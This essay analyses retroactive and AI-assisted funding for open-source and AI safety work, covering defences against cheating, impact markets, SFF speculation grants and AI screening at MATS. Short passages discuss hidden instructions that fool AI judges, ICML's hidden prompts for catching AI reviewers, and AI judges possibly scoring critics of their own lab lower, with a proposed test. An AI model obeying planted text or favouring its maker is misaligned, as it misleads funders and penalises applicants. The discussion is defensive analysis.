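| None | | $190,000 |
| Secret weights | Expected gain falls to $4,000 | $76,000 |
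| Several models | Detection rises to 10% | $90,000 |
| Delayed payment | Detection rises to 15% | $57,000 |
| Auditing 20% at random | Audits catch 90% of the cheats they examine | $35,000 |
| Human appeal | One in ten detected cheats talks their way out | $212,000 |

All five together bring the penalty down to about $9,100, if the methods of detection work independently. A deposit could cover that.

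Secret weights work by making applicants guess which metrics to inflate. Suppose only one of five metrics counts, faking it wins $10,000, and each metric costs $3,000 to fake. An applicant who knows which one counts makes $7,000, while one who picks a metric at random loses $1,000 on average. But if each metric costs only $500 to fake, an applicant can fake all five and still make $7,500.

Keeping the weights secret also stops working once payments are published. Anyone with a spreadsheet could have estimated Season 7's weights by comparing the first payment's amounts for about 200 projects with largely public data. Optimism may not have tried to keep the weights secret. According to an unofficial forum reply in *The Evolution of Retro Funding in 2025*, they would stay confidential until the end of the season, but Open Source Observer put them in a public repository, so the reply was probably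 wrong.

Having several models vote on an application protects against manipulation less than it seems to. If a hidden instruction fools each of three models 70% of the time, and they fail independently, a majority vote fails 78% of the time. If it fools each model 5% of the time, the vote fails in fewer than 1% of cases. With independent failures, voting helps only when each model is fooled less than half the time. The failures probably aren't independent, since Wang and colleagues report that attacks developed on one model often work on others. A better use of a second model is to send an application to a person whenever the two disagree sharply.

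Delaying payment gives a funder more time to detect fakes. In He and colleagues' data, 84% of the repositories with fake stars were active for less than ten days, so a funder that checked again after six months would have caught many of them. But honest developers also have to wait, and some can't afford to. Paying in instalments is a reasonable compromise. If a funder has a 20% chance of catching a cheat before each of six payments, the cheat collects about half the money on average, compared with 80% for a single payment after one check. This assumes that the checks are independent, but a check that misses a problem once may well miss it again.

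Random audits seem the most useful of these defences, because applicants can't avoid them by learning the formula. A retroactive auditor can also examine finished work. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which auditors' accuracy rose from 55% to 82% when they could see the code, logs and records of the runs behind a paper. But failing an audit needs to carry a penalty beyond losing the award. If a funder audits one project in five and can only withhold payment, a person with 100 junk projects still gets paid for about 80.

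Deposits supply the penalty directly, but a $9,100 deposit would keep out the independent developers whom retroactive funding already serves badly. A funder could ask for deposits only from applicants with no record, or let an established project vouch for a new one and share the penalty. The bond that Yeung and colleagues propose for Deep Funding would need a separate rule to punish faked evidence.

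### Secrecy and the right to contest a result

Allowing appeals slightly weakens deterrence, because some cheats will win. Appeals are still worth having because they make heavy penalties tolerable. If a detector wrongly accuses 2% of honest applicants and appeals clear four in five of them, the share of honest applicants who are penalized falls to 0.4%.

Applicants can't appeal properly if the funder keeps its scoring formula secret. Suppose a library's score falls because the funder's data missed half its users. The maintainers need to know the formula's weights to show how much funding the error cost them, or even to tell whether it mattered. Publishing the weights at the end of a season helps only if the funder has held back enough money to correct its mistakes.

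Optimism made the code for its evaluation algorithms public. During Season 7, the code's maintainers reviewed reported problems weekly, according to *Improving metrics and evaluation algos for Retro Funding*, and the algorithms stayed open source in Season 8. Publishing the code makes cheating easier to plan, but it also lets rival applicants look for cheating, which they have good reason to do because fake transactions take money from them.

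A funder can publish its rules and keep its checks secret. ICML's reviewers knew the rules they had agreed to, and only the phrases in each paper were secret. The method was public for almost the whole review period and still caught hundreds of people. Some researchers still object to hidden prompts. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Atito calls them a "poor mechanism" that does not address the larger problems of peer review. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, reported "overwhelming support" from researchers.

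I'd publish the formula, the data and each project's score, and keep secret only which projects the auditors will pick. Picking them at random achieves most of what secret weights are meant to achieve, and an applicant who loses money can still see why.

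## Paying for AI safety research after the fact

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Funders who want to reward it afterwards have much less evidence of its value than they would for software. They can count a software library's downloads and the projects that depend on it, but they have no such counts for a paper warning that a training method is dangerous. If a lab quietly drops the method, outsiders may never connect that decision to the paper. The research may also matter only years later, once the systems it was meant for exist. Few people can judge the work well, even with AI tools.

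Useful findings can also do harm. A technique that makes AI models easier to control may make them more capable too, and a funder couldn't tell whether it had by counting the technique's users.

Charitable funders have tried two ways of paying for such work late: markets in impact certificates, and grants that a later funding round repays.

### From certificates to markets

An impact certificate is a tradable claim to the reward that a finished project may later receive. Christiano (2014), in *Certificates of impact*, proposed that a buyer should pay as much as they would have spent to do the work themselves, knowing how it turned out. Christiano and Grace, in *$10k of experimental EA funding*, then offered to buy certificates in several rounds. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.)

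Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* (2022) added investors to retroactive funding. In an example from the blog's author, Scott Alexander, investors pay $1 million for all the shares in a plan to cure malaria in Senegal. If the plan works and does $5 million worth of good, a charitable funder buys the shares for $5 million. If it fails, the investors lose their money. The funder has to judge only what happened, which is easier than predicting it, according to Buterin's founding claim.

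The funder gains if investors are better than it is at picking projects. Suppose each project costs $1 million. A funder who is right a quarter of the time spends $4 million per success, while an investor who is right half the time spends $2 million. If the funder instead buys each success from the investor at a price between those two amounts, both are better off. But when everyone can see that a project is good, the profit goes to whoever buys its shares first.

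A lawyer told Alexander that certificates are unregistered securities under American law, so the market should sell them only to accredited investors (roughly, people who earn over $200,000 a year). The lawyer also said that purchases would not be tax-deductible.

### Eighteen forecasting projects

In March 2023 Astral Codex Ten and Manifold Markets, a prediction market company, ran a trial with projects about forecasting. They promised at least $20,000 for successful work, and investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. Six months later, five judges valued each project, and the median set the price. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results* gives these examples:

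| Project | Investment | Final value of all shares | Investors received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality classes at the University of Maryland | $300 for 100% | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Manifolio, a tool for sizing bets | $4,000 for 75% | $9,200 | $6,900 |
| OPTIC, a student forecasting contest (largest investor) | $3,306 for 66% | $9,200 | $6,072 |
| A study of long-term forecasts | $3,000 for nearly 100% | $2,000 | $2,000 |

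At the judges' prices, only the Maryland classes made a profit. Alexander and Austin Chen of Manifold then raised their offers for two other projects, which increased the total from $21,125 to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three. Investors as a group still lost at least 19%, because two founders had kept shares worth $4,324.

In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, Chen said he thought the total was misleading. The best-funded project received $8,000 to subsidise betting on the exchange Polymarket, and a relative of its founder supplied about $7,400 of that. Excluding this project, investors spent about $26,000 on work that the judges valued at $21,000 to $31,000.

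The market also failed to fund the Base Rate Times, a news-style page of forecasts that the judges liked. Nobody invested because its founder had valued it at $20,000. The founder built it anyway, and the judges valued it at $6,000. An ordinary grant could have covered the cost of building it without anyone agreeing on a share price.

Unfinished work caused the most trouble. Devansh Mehta, later one of Deep Funding's operators, was building an impact market for investigative journalism in India. One judge, Marcus Abramovitch, valued the project at $50,000, but the median valuation was $1,000. The mean would have been at least $10,000. The judges still had to predict how unfinished work would turn out, although Alexander had hoped that certificates would "free us from having to play prophet".

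Alexander therefore let Mehta and his main investor choose between $1,000 immediately and up to $10,000 after the project ended. Abramovitch put the chance of the project being worth over $1 million at 5–10%. At those odds, a $10,000 payment has an expected value of only $500 to $1,000, so waiting made sense only if a more modest success was also likely. Capping the reward removes most of the reason to fund projects that will probably fail but could be very valuable, which include much safety research.

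One commenter argued that investors will choose projects that can show results before the payout date, and that work on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) therefore needs much later dates.

In his notes as a judge, Manifold Markets' *Austin's Scores*, Chen describes the judging as mostly checking whether people had delivered what they promised. He felt any of his dollar values could be wrong by a factor of two and, like Optimism's voters, was more confident in his ranking. He also found himself tending to judge projects by what they had cost instead of what they had achieved. Alexander rated the trial 4 out of 10, and Chen rated it 6.

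### Why the markets stayed small

Manifund, the charitable funding platform that grew out of this trial, ran a larger market in 2024 with over 50 proposals, some of them on AI alignment. Five funders agreed to consider buying successful projects a year later, and Manifund reported that together they gave away $5 million to $33 million a year. Investors would receive "charitable dollars", which they could only donate.

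Austin Chen's *What happened to impact markets?* (2026) doesn't report what that market paid out. Chen concludes that small tests "didn't pan out" because few people have an investor's judgment and coordinating everyone takes too much effort. When he offered a conference session on the subject in 2026, nobody signed up, although the speakers included Christiano and Alexander. He still considers impact markets the best method known for coordinating philanthropy at scale, and thinks language models could make unusual assets easier to price.

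For now, Chen suggests that founders set up ordinary companies. Small funders could buy shares, and large funders could pay the company for good work. This relies on established law instead of a new kind of certificate, but funders would still have to decide what the work was worth. It may also pull researchers towards work that paying customers want.

Manifund now mostly does regranting, in which it gives experts a budget to award as they see fit. Its *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants for the 2025 programme. Only one, which paid about $1,000 for presenting a poster, has "retroactive" in its title.

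### What a late payment is worth

Suppose a researcher may receive $100,000 in three years, with a probability of 30%. The expected payment is $30,000, and its value today is

0.3 × $100,000 / (1 + r)³

where r is the yearly return that an investor could earn elsewhere. An investor with no special liking for risk would offer no more than this, so a researcher who needs $100,000 now would have to promise investors a much larger reward:

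| Yearly return elsewhere | Value today of the possible $100,000 | Reward needed to raise $100,000 today |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25,900 | $386,000 |
| 10% | $22,500 | $444,000 |
| 20% | $17,400 | $576,000 |

A large reward isn't wasteful if the 30% reflects only the chance that the research succeeds, because the funder pays nothing for failures. But if it also reflects doubt that the funder will pay, which is reasonable after Optimism's pause, a funder that keeps its word pays more than it needed to. Suppose the research has a 60% chance of success, but investors see only a 50% chance that the funder will pay for a success. At a 10% return, they still demand $444,000. If they trusted the funder completely, half as much, $222,000, would be enough.

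Retroactive payment can also fail to produce any new research. A reader replying to Chen argued that most of the rewarded work would have happened anyway. Researchers who do depend on the money may be unable to wait three years for it, so someone has to advance it.

### Speculation grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advances money in this way. It organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, much of them for AI safety. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025) describes about 40 "Speculators", who between them can direct around $20 million, up from $4 million at the start. The process works like this:

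1. An organisation applies, and any Speculator can approve a speculation grant from their own budget.
2. SFF's main round evaluates the application later. If it recommends a total of Z and the organisation has already received Y, SFF pays the larger of Z − Y and zero.
3. SFF refills the Speculator's budget according to how highly the main round's evaluators, called Recommenders, value the grant.

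In SFF's example, Alice has a budget of $200,000 and approves a $50,000 grant. The Recommenders consider it as valuable as $33,000 spent on the round's best use of money. Tallinn has chosen to repay three times that value, so Alice's budget becomes

$200,000 − $50,000 + 3 × $33,000 = $249,000

If the Recommenders had put the figure at $10,000, Alice would have been left with $180,000. She can't keep any of this money, but good choices give her more influence over later grants.

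The scheme solves much of the cash problem. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules for 2026, most organisations receive a speculation grant within a month of approval, while a main round takes six to eight months. The advances are substantial, too:

| Round | Recommended in total | Already paid as speculation grants | Paid beyond the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $19.01 million | $3.99 million | $0.85 million |
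| 2025 | $34.33 million | $6.15 million | $0.59 million |

These figures come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The excess was about 18% of the money advanced in 2024 and 9% in 2025. In the largest cases, Speculators misjudged what the Recommenders would want. For example, the Secure AI Project received $520,000 in advance but a recommendation of only $383,000.

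A small excess is weak evidence that Speculators choose well, because most advances are small. SecureBio, for example, received $20,000 before the Recommenders proposed $754,000, so there was little risk that the advance would exceed the proposal. The main round also rarely includes applications that Speculators turned down, since over 95% of the applications evaluated in it already had a speculation grant.

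SFF's scheme settles the money retroactively, but the main round comes only months after the advance, too early to see most of the research's results. Speculators therefore gain by predicting the Recommenders' opinions. Five of the nine Recommenders whom SFF named in 2025 also appear on its public list of Speculators. SFF ignores a Recommender's own valuations when it settles that person's grants, but it can't remove opinions that the whole group shares. Holding back part of each settlement for five years would let SFF judge Speculators by what the research achieved.

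### Profiting from harmful gambles

Suppose a project is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 20 units of harm. Its expected value is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5

A funder who pays for good outcomes and can't charge for bad ones offers the project's backers

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = +5

Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022) objected in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* that retroactive funding can reward projects that everybody agrees will do more harm than good. Anyone who can run such a project for less than the expected retroactive payment should expect a profit. They considered this problem most serious for work on existential risks, where they warned that projects can spread dangerous information, bring powerful AI closer or intensify competition between AI labs.

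Traders can't correct the problem by betting against a bad project. If its certificates have a 10% chance of being worth $1 million and are otherwise worth nothing, their fair price is $100,000, and anyone who sells them short for less will lose money on average. The price accurately forecasts what the funder will pay, but that amount is a poor guide to how much good the project will do. A market may also attract bad projects, because the projects that need it most are those every ordinary funder has turned down.

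Some people replied that ordinary companies work the same way, since shareholders can lose no more than they invested. That is true, but a company with a bad product usually shrinks, and the people it harms can sue. Publishing a dangerous technique does permanent damage in a single act, and the victims may never learn who caused it.

### Testing three remedies

Denis Drescher, who co-founded an early impact market, proposed that funders pay either a project's expected value when it began or the value of its actual result, whichever is lower. The project above had an expected value of −5 at the start, so it would earn nothing even if it went well.

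This works only if funders can ignore what they now know. Once the project has succeeded, a funder may feel that success was always likely. If the funder puts the original chance at 80% instead of 50%, the estimate becomes 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = +4, and the funder pays for the project. Investors who foresee this mistake can expect 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is enough to launch a cheap project.

The rule also underpays good long shots. A project with a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good, and no risk of harm, has an expected value of 10. Under Drescher's rule it earns 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so its backers expect only 1. A funder could fix this by using the original estimate only to decide whether a project qualifies, then paying for the full result, so that the long shot's backers would expect 10. But if the funder wrongly approved the harmful project, its backers would again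 expect 5.

Either version needs nearly every funder to cooperate. If there is a 20% chance that some careless funder will pay the full 10 for a success, the harmful project's backers can expect to receive 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.

A market could instead exclude risky fields, which would be reasonable for a general charity market. But AI safety is one of those fields, so its funders would be excluding everything they want to pay for. Drescher's team offered to review each project, promising to "curate the marketplace with an iron fist", and to concentrate on finished texts such as papers. Alexander thinks spotting possible harm is easier than predicting success, which seems right, but the review can prevent damage only if it happens before publication.

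Whether a review is enough to make the market beneficial depends on how much harm the bad projects do. Suppose 90 projects have an expected value of +1 each and ten have −5 each, for a total of 40. A review that stops eight of the harmful projects and wrongly rejects nine good ones raises the total to 81 − 10 = 71. If each harmful project is worth −50, the total after the same review is 81 − 100 = −19, so the market would still do more harm than good.

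Deposits would make the backers pay for harm. With a deposit of 20 on the original project, their expected return is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, which matches the project's value to the world. But if the funder recognises the harm only half the time, the deposit must be 40. For safety research, the backers might also have to leave it untouched for a decade. Such deposits would shut out independent researchers, as deposits against cheating would.

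Insurance would spread the cost. One commenter gave the example of Bob, whose project has a 50% chance of saving one life and a 50% chance of killing two people. Bob would need to buy insurance before starting, possibly before he has thought of selling a certificate, at a price that reflects one expected death. No insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, so neither deposits nor insurance can cover the worst harms.

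For AI safety, the best option is probably to review projects before they start and pay for full results afterwards. This loses some of the appeal of retroactive funding, because somebody must still predict how each project could go wrong. SFF's Speculators already review each project before it gets money, and they can't keep any profit from a lucky gamble. They might still gain influence from a lucky gamble, since SFF's published formula describes no penalty beyond losing the amount granted.

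### Manifund's early grants in hindsight

In 2026 Manifund reviewed some of its early regrants, most of them for AI safety. Its main example is Timaeus, a research group that received $143,000 in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received a $160 million grant. Manifund calculates that if its grant to Timaeus had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the whole regranting programme had spent.

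That calculation treats a charity's income as its achievement. Early investors in a company own something worth more when its value rises, but when a charity receives $160 million, other donors have spent that money, largely on work the charity has yet to do. The grant shows that a large funder now thinks highly of the group. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't establish that the group's research has made AI safer.

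Some of the other examples better show the value of hindsight. Neuronpedia was a game when it received $2,500 in July 2023. It became a tool that researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic use to study the inside of AI models. A $190,000 grant paid for 3,600 questions about hazardous knowledge, which became a standard test of whether a model has "unlearned" such knowledge. No proposal could have shown in 2023 that other researchers would adopt these tools. Similarly, in the forecasting trial, Chen initially dismissed two of the three projects he later considered the best.

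Manifund deliberately chose successes for its review, partly using a ranking by Claude. The programme has backed 201 projects, and the review names seven recipients, who received about $740,000, or 14% of the money. Manifund argues that a few big successes can justify a whole programme. That is true if the other grants merely failed, because a failed grant loses only the money spent on it. But a grant that sped up a dangerous capability could do enough harm to outweigh several successes, and a review of the best results would not include it.

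## AI help in choosing AI safety projects and researchers

Funders need AI safety experts to review projects before they start and to judge the results afterwards. Such experts are scarce, so some funders and training programmes now use AI for part of the work.

### More money and applicants than judges

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project received over 800 applications and funded 60. Expert reviewers examined only the 101 shortlisted proposals in depth, and the rest got a shorter assessment. MATS, a fellowship that places new safety researchers with experienced mentors, had 2,203 applicants for about 120 places in summer 2026, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*.

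Astral Codex Ten's grants programme, which covers many fields, funded 42 of 654 applications and turned down some good ideas because it couldn't evaluate them in enough depth (*ACX Grants Results 2025*, 2025). Those rejections are more direct evidence that judges are scarce than a low acceptance rate, which could also result from a shortage of money or good ideas. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found a shortage of senior researchers to supervise newcomers. Those researchers are also the obvious people to judge applications, but that would leave them less time to supervise.

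New donors have probably made the shortage worse in 2026. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates how much each funder gives to AI safety and how many staff work on it:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, the largest funder | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
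| OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns part of OpenAI | $0 | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| All nine funders with both figures | $541 million | $1.78 billion | 107 |

Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money may be counted twice because funders give through each other. Taken at face value, they mean giving will more than triple in a year, to about $17 million per staff member. The bulletin has no staff numbers for 2025, but staff are unlikely to have tripled too.

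Much more money may follow. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, worth about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. But the pledges are for charity in general, and *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* predicts a delay between a stock market listing and the donations.

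### Manival's web searches

Manifund built Manival, a tool that scores funding proposals, in a couple of weeks. It works in three steps:

1. The funder chooses what to assess, such as the project leaders' expertise or how convincingly the project's plan leads to its goal.
2. For each of these fields, Perplexity's Sonar, an AI search tool, looks for evidence online and returns a score with its reasons.
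3. Anthropic's Claude Opus reads the scores and reasons and gives the project an overall score from 0 to 10.

Funders can choose different fields in Manival. One of its developers cares most about the team, while another wants to know what the team would otherwise do with its time.

One commenter tried Manival on an applicant they knew and was surprised by the low score. The applicant had lost points for giving no information about the team's background, although the application included plenty. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but the mistake is serious because the score looks the same whether the team is weak or the software missed the evidence. If a project deserves 8 in each of four fields, but the software finds nothing for one and scores it 2, a simple average falls from 8 to 6.5. A safer tool would mark the field as "not found" and ask the applicant for the missing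 information.

Manifund expected Manival to be most useful for "flagging potentially great projects to look into", with people still making the decisions. A project that scored too low would therefore lose attention, but not necessarily a grant. Newcomers need that attention most, but Manival's web searches will probably find the least information about them.

Manifund also suggested that applicants run their own proposals through the tool to see what needs clarifying. This would help an honest applicant who forgot to mention something. It would also let any applicant keep rewriting a proposal until the score rises, which can happen without any change to the research.

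### grantmaking.ai's human judges

grantmaking.ai used three human reviewers for its $1 million round in 2026. According to Manifund, which handled the payments, the round offered $5,000 to $50,000 each to projects that reduce existential risks from AI. One of the reviewers runs MATS, so even this new funder drew on the same small group of judges as existing funders.

According to a summer snapshot of its Manifund account, the round had paid 18 grants worth $557,800 and had eight more pending, worth $239,650. About a fifth of the money was still uncommitted. The notes on six of the grants credit the same reviewer's recommendation. grantmaking.ai doesn't seem to have published a final report, so it isn't clear how the reviewers spent the rest or how many applications they rejected.

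The round mainly funded future work, so it was not retroactive. But recipients agreed to post public quarterly updates, which would give a later judge, human or AI, some evidence of what they achieved with the money.

### The screen at MATS

The most detailed data on AI screening in AI safety come from 31 analyses of the MATS fellowship, apparently by MATS (2026) itself. They read like internal work but appear on a separate website, and MATS doesn't seem to have publicly confirmed that it published them. MATS's *Summer 2026*, on the fellowship's own site, gives matching numbers of fellows and mentors but doesn't mention an AI screen.

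According to the analyses, selection had three stages:

1. A language model screened all 2,203 applicants and passed 1,991. It also advised research groups on individual applicants, with four possible answers from "strong advance" to "strong reject".
2. A language model graded the remaining applicants against rubrics, and the best scores went through.
3. Applicants chose research groups. Each group could see the AI's advice, and ranked the applicants it wanted.

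MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* compares the advice with the groups' choices for 9,143 pairs of an applicant and a group:

| AI's advice | Pairs | Ranked by the group | Share ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong advance | 2,058 | 122 | 5.9% |
| Lean advance | 6,282 | 129 | 2.1% |
| Lean reject | 801 | 6 | 0.7% |
| Strong reject | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 9,143 | 257 | 2.8% |

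The AI had advised "advance" for 251 of the 257 ranked pairs, a recall of 97.7%. But it gave that advice for 91% of all pairs, so picking the same number at random would have caught about 234 of the 257.

Groups ranked 3.0% of the pairs that the AI advanced, barely above the 2.8% they ranked overall. Even perfect advice could have raised this only to 3.1%, because the AI advanced 8,340 pairs and groups ranked only 257 in total. But groups ranked "strong advance" pairs about eight times as often as "lean reject" pairs, so the advice did carry some information.

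The AI's advice wouldn't have saved the groups much work, though. If they had skipped every pair that it advised them to reject, they would have read 9% fewer pairs and lost six of their choices. If they had read only the strong advances, they would have read 77% fewer pairs but lost more than half of their choices.

The advice also worked much worse for some groups. All six misses came from three of the 46 groups. One of these groups ranked three of the 11 applicants (27%) that the AI advised rejecting, but only 14% of those it advised advancing. For another, the AI advised rejecting 82% of applicants, including two of the five that the group wanted.

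### The missing rejections

The 97.7% excludes everyone who never reached a research group. The number who did is 804 in one analysis and 1,059 in another. Even by the higher count, the earlier stages removed 1,144 people. If groups would have wanted just 2% of them, the process lost about 23 good applicants, compared with the 189 people whom groups ranked.

The groups saw the AI's advice, so their choices also weren't independent of it. A busy mentor might carefully read an application marked "strong advance" and skim one marked "lean reject", which would make the advice look accurate even if it were wrong.

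The score from the second stage has a similar problem. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* covers applicants for experimental research. A ranked applicant had a higher score than an unranked one 82% of the time across the whole pool, but only 68% of the time among those who reached a group. Guessing would give 50%. The first figure is higher largely because the score kept low scorers from reaching a group.

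Fourteen applicants missed the cutoff but advanced to the groups because they had done very well on a coding test, which offers a small test of the AI's rejections. Groups ranked five of them (36%). MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* compares them with the 14 lowest scorers who advanced normally, none of whom any group ranked. That comparison is unconvincing because those 14 can't have advanced on their scores, which averaged 0.06 out of 4, while rejected applicants averaged 1.78. A better comparison is with all the experimental applicants who reached a group, of whom groups ranked 19%. The coding-test applicants did at least that well, though 14 people are too few to show that they were better.

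MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* recommends rejecting everyone below about the 30th to 40th percentile of those who reach the groups, claiming that they have almost no chance. But its own table shows that groups ranked 19% of applicants in the lowest tenth and 30% in the third-lowest. A cutoff at the 30th percentile would have removed about 32 of the table's 130 ranked applicants. Method notes elsewhere in the set mention a CLAUDE.md file, which normally holds instructions for Anthropic's coding tool. An AI therefore probably helped with the analysis, and perhaps nobody checked its conclusions against the numbers.

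### Being chosen and doing good work

A research group's choice is itself only a prediction. One MATS group, run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI, gave applicants a five-hour engineering test that it had designed independently. For the 87 people who finished the test, MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation close to zero between their test scores and their AI-graded scores (0.05, with a plausible range of −0.17 to 0.26). All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, which shrinks the differences between them, so the correlation among all applicants would probably be higher.

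Mentors' ratings of fellows during the programme would be a better standard, but the 2026 fellows had not yet been rated when the analyses appeared. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that application information explained 8% to 34% of the variation in those ratings in three earlier cohorts. The coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. An AI could therefore learn to predict selection very well without getting any better at finding good researchers.

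MATS also forbids applicants to write their applications with language models, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. A detector still flagged at least one answer from 37% of the applicants it checked. *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* examines one question that nearly everyone answered. Groups ranked 5.1% of applicants whose answer the detector flagged and 9.7% of those whose answer it classified as human-written. The flagged applicants may have been weaker, or reviewers may have disliked the style. Detectors also make mistakes, so wrong flags may have hurt some honest applicants.

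### When a lab's model judges its critics

AI safety researchers often look for faults in products made by the companies that build the best AI judges. Manival takes its final score from Claude, so Claude would score an applicant who wanted to expose one of its own flaws.

People in AI safety already worry about funding from AI labs. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* discusses what happens when an AI company's employees become the main donors to the organisations meant to oversee it. According to *We need unhobbled donors*, METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation. The Alignment Project, by contrast, gets £5.6 million of its £27 million from OpenAI. But even an organisation that refuses a lab's donations could lose a grant from another funder because that lab's model gave it a low score.

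A lab wouldn't have to intend this. Its model may have learned from training that the company's methods are sound, or may treat a plan to provoke dangerous behaviour as dangerous in itself. Nobody seems to have tested whether models mark down research that criticises their makers, but a funder could do so cheaply. It would write each test proposal in two versions that differ only in which lab's model the research would criticise, then have both labs' models score them. The results might look like this:

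| | Research criticises lab A | Research criticises lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A's model scores it | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Lab B's model scores it | 6.4 | 6.3 |

If research on lab A were simply less useful, both models would score it lower. Here each model is harsher on critics of its own lab. The combined bias is

(6.6 − 6.0) − (6.3 − 6.4) = 0.7 points

or 0.35 points per model on average.

This test can't detect a bias that all the labs' models share, such as the tendency of Li and colleagues' three models to give lower scores to papers about failures, risks or limitations.

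Leaving a lab's model out of decisions about that lab's critics is easy and worth doing. The funder could use other companies' models, but a rival's model might be too generous to those critics, so the funder should run the same test on those models. Using a hosted model also sends the application to the company's servers, and researchers may not want a lab to learn in advance how they plan to test it. Running an open-weight model on the funder's own computers avoids this.

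### One model for the whole field

A researcher whom one funder rejects can usually try another. This helps unusual projects, because different judges make different mistakes. Suppose each of five funders has a 60% chance of wrongly rejecting a good but unusual project. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five reject it is

0.6⁵ ≈ 8%

If all five follow the same model's score, the chance is 60%.

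In 2026, MATS began using one set of AI-graded scores to decide whom most of its research groups could consider. Previously, each group had reviewed its own applicants. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* found that groups studying the inner workings of models value mathematics and research skills, while those working on controlling AI systems value software engineering and the ability to work with people. A single score is therefore a compromise between these preferences.

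The formula for experimental research also favours people already close to the field. It is

score = 0.50 × research + 0.35 × technical + 0.15 × soft skills

but the research part counts in full only if the applicant's experience matches the groups they applied to. For a "distant" background, the formula multiplies it by 0.6. An applicant with top marks of 4 in everything would score 4 with closely related experience and 3.2 without it. Relevant experience does help people start quickly, but this rule would mark down an excellent biologist or economist who might bring new ideas.

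Human judgment is already concentrated, though. Coefficient Giving expects to provide more than half of the 2026 money in the bulletin's table, and a few people judge for several programmes. An AI that applied different standards could give unusual projects another chance. This would help more if funders used different models and criteria and didn't show the models each other's decisions. One of Manival's developers instead suggested having it check whether a large funder had once supported a project but since declined to fund it again. The check could reveal a real problem with the project, but it would also spread that funder's mistakes.

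### A trial for a safety funder

No AI safety funder seems to have tested an AI judge's ratings against what projects later achieved. A funder could adapt the experiment in *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025). People and GPT-4 each graded 697 applications to teach in rural Ghana, and a random draw decided which grade counted. Neither the candidates nor their interviewers knew the result.

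When GPT-4's grade counted, the hiring rate rose by about 11 percentage points. When human graders saw GPT-4's grade before finalising their own, the rate didn't improve significantly, partly because they often overruled it. Using GPT-4's grades may have raised the rate partly because more people were interviewed, since anyone whose grade reached a fixed cutoff got an interview. The study also didn't measure how well the people hired taught.

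A safety funder with 800 applications could go further:

1. **Blind scores.** People and AI models from at least two companies decide separately which applications to fund, without seeing names or each other's answers. At MATS the groups saw the AI's advice, and so did Deep Funding's jurors in Verdict, so their agreement with it proved little.
2. **Appeals.** Applicants see the facts that the scorers relied on and can correct them before any money goes out. This would have caught the mistake in Manival. The funder keeps both the original and the corrected scores, to learn how often the AI gets facts wrong.
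3. **Random funding, including of AI rejections.** People first remove any project that could do serious harm. The funder then draws grants at random from each combination of human and AI verdicts. MATS and the Indian screening study couldn't show what became of the people and proposals that the AI rejected.
4. **A review after two years.** New judges, who don't know the original scores, assess what each project achieved. Most earlier tests measured only whether the AI agreed with people.

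Here is an invented set of results:

| People's verdict | AI's verdict | Applications | Grants | Useful results | Estimated useful projects in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | Fund | 100 | 60 | 24 | 40 |
| Fund | Reject | 80 | 60 | 15 | 20 |
| Reject | Fund | 80 | 60 | 9 | 12 |
| Reject | Reject | 540 | 20 | 1 | 27 |

The last column scales the results up to the whole group. For example, 24 useful results from 60 grants suggest 40 useful projects among 100 applications. The AI would have approved an estimated 52 of the 99 useful projects, or 53%, and people would have approved 60. If the funder had paid only for projects that people approved, it would have calculated that the AI found 40 of 60, or 67%, and would have seen none of the useful projects that people rejected.

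The estimate for projects that both people and the AI rejected is very rough. With one success in 20 grants, that group could plausibly contain anywhere from one to about 130 successes. The two groups where they disagreed are large enough to reveal a big difference. If 30% of one group and 10% of the other produced useful results, the trial would detect the difference nearly four times in five. It would usually miss a gap as small as the one in the table.

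At $25,000 per grant, the trial would cost $5 million, less than 0.3% of what the nine funders expect to give in 2026. Finding the judges would be harder than finding the money. If two people each spent half an hour on every application, the scoring alone would take 800 hours, so the trial would make the shortage worse before it could help.

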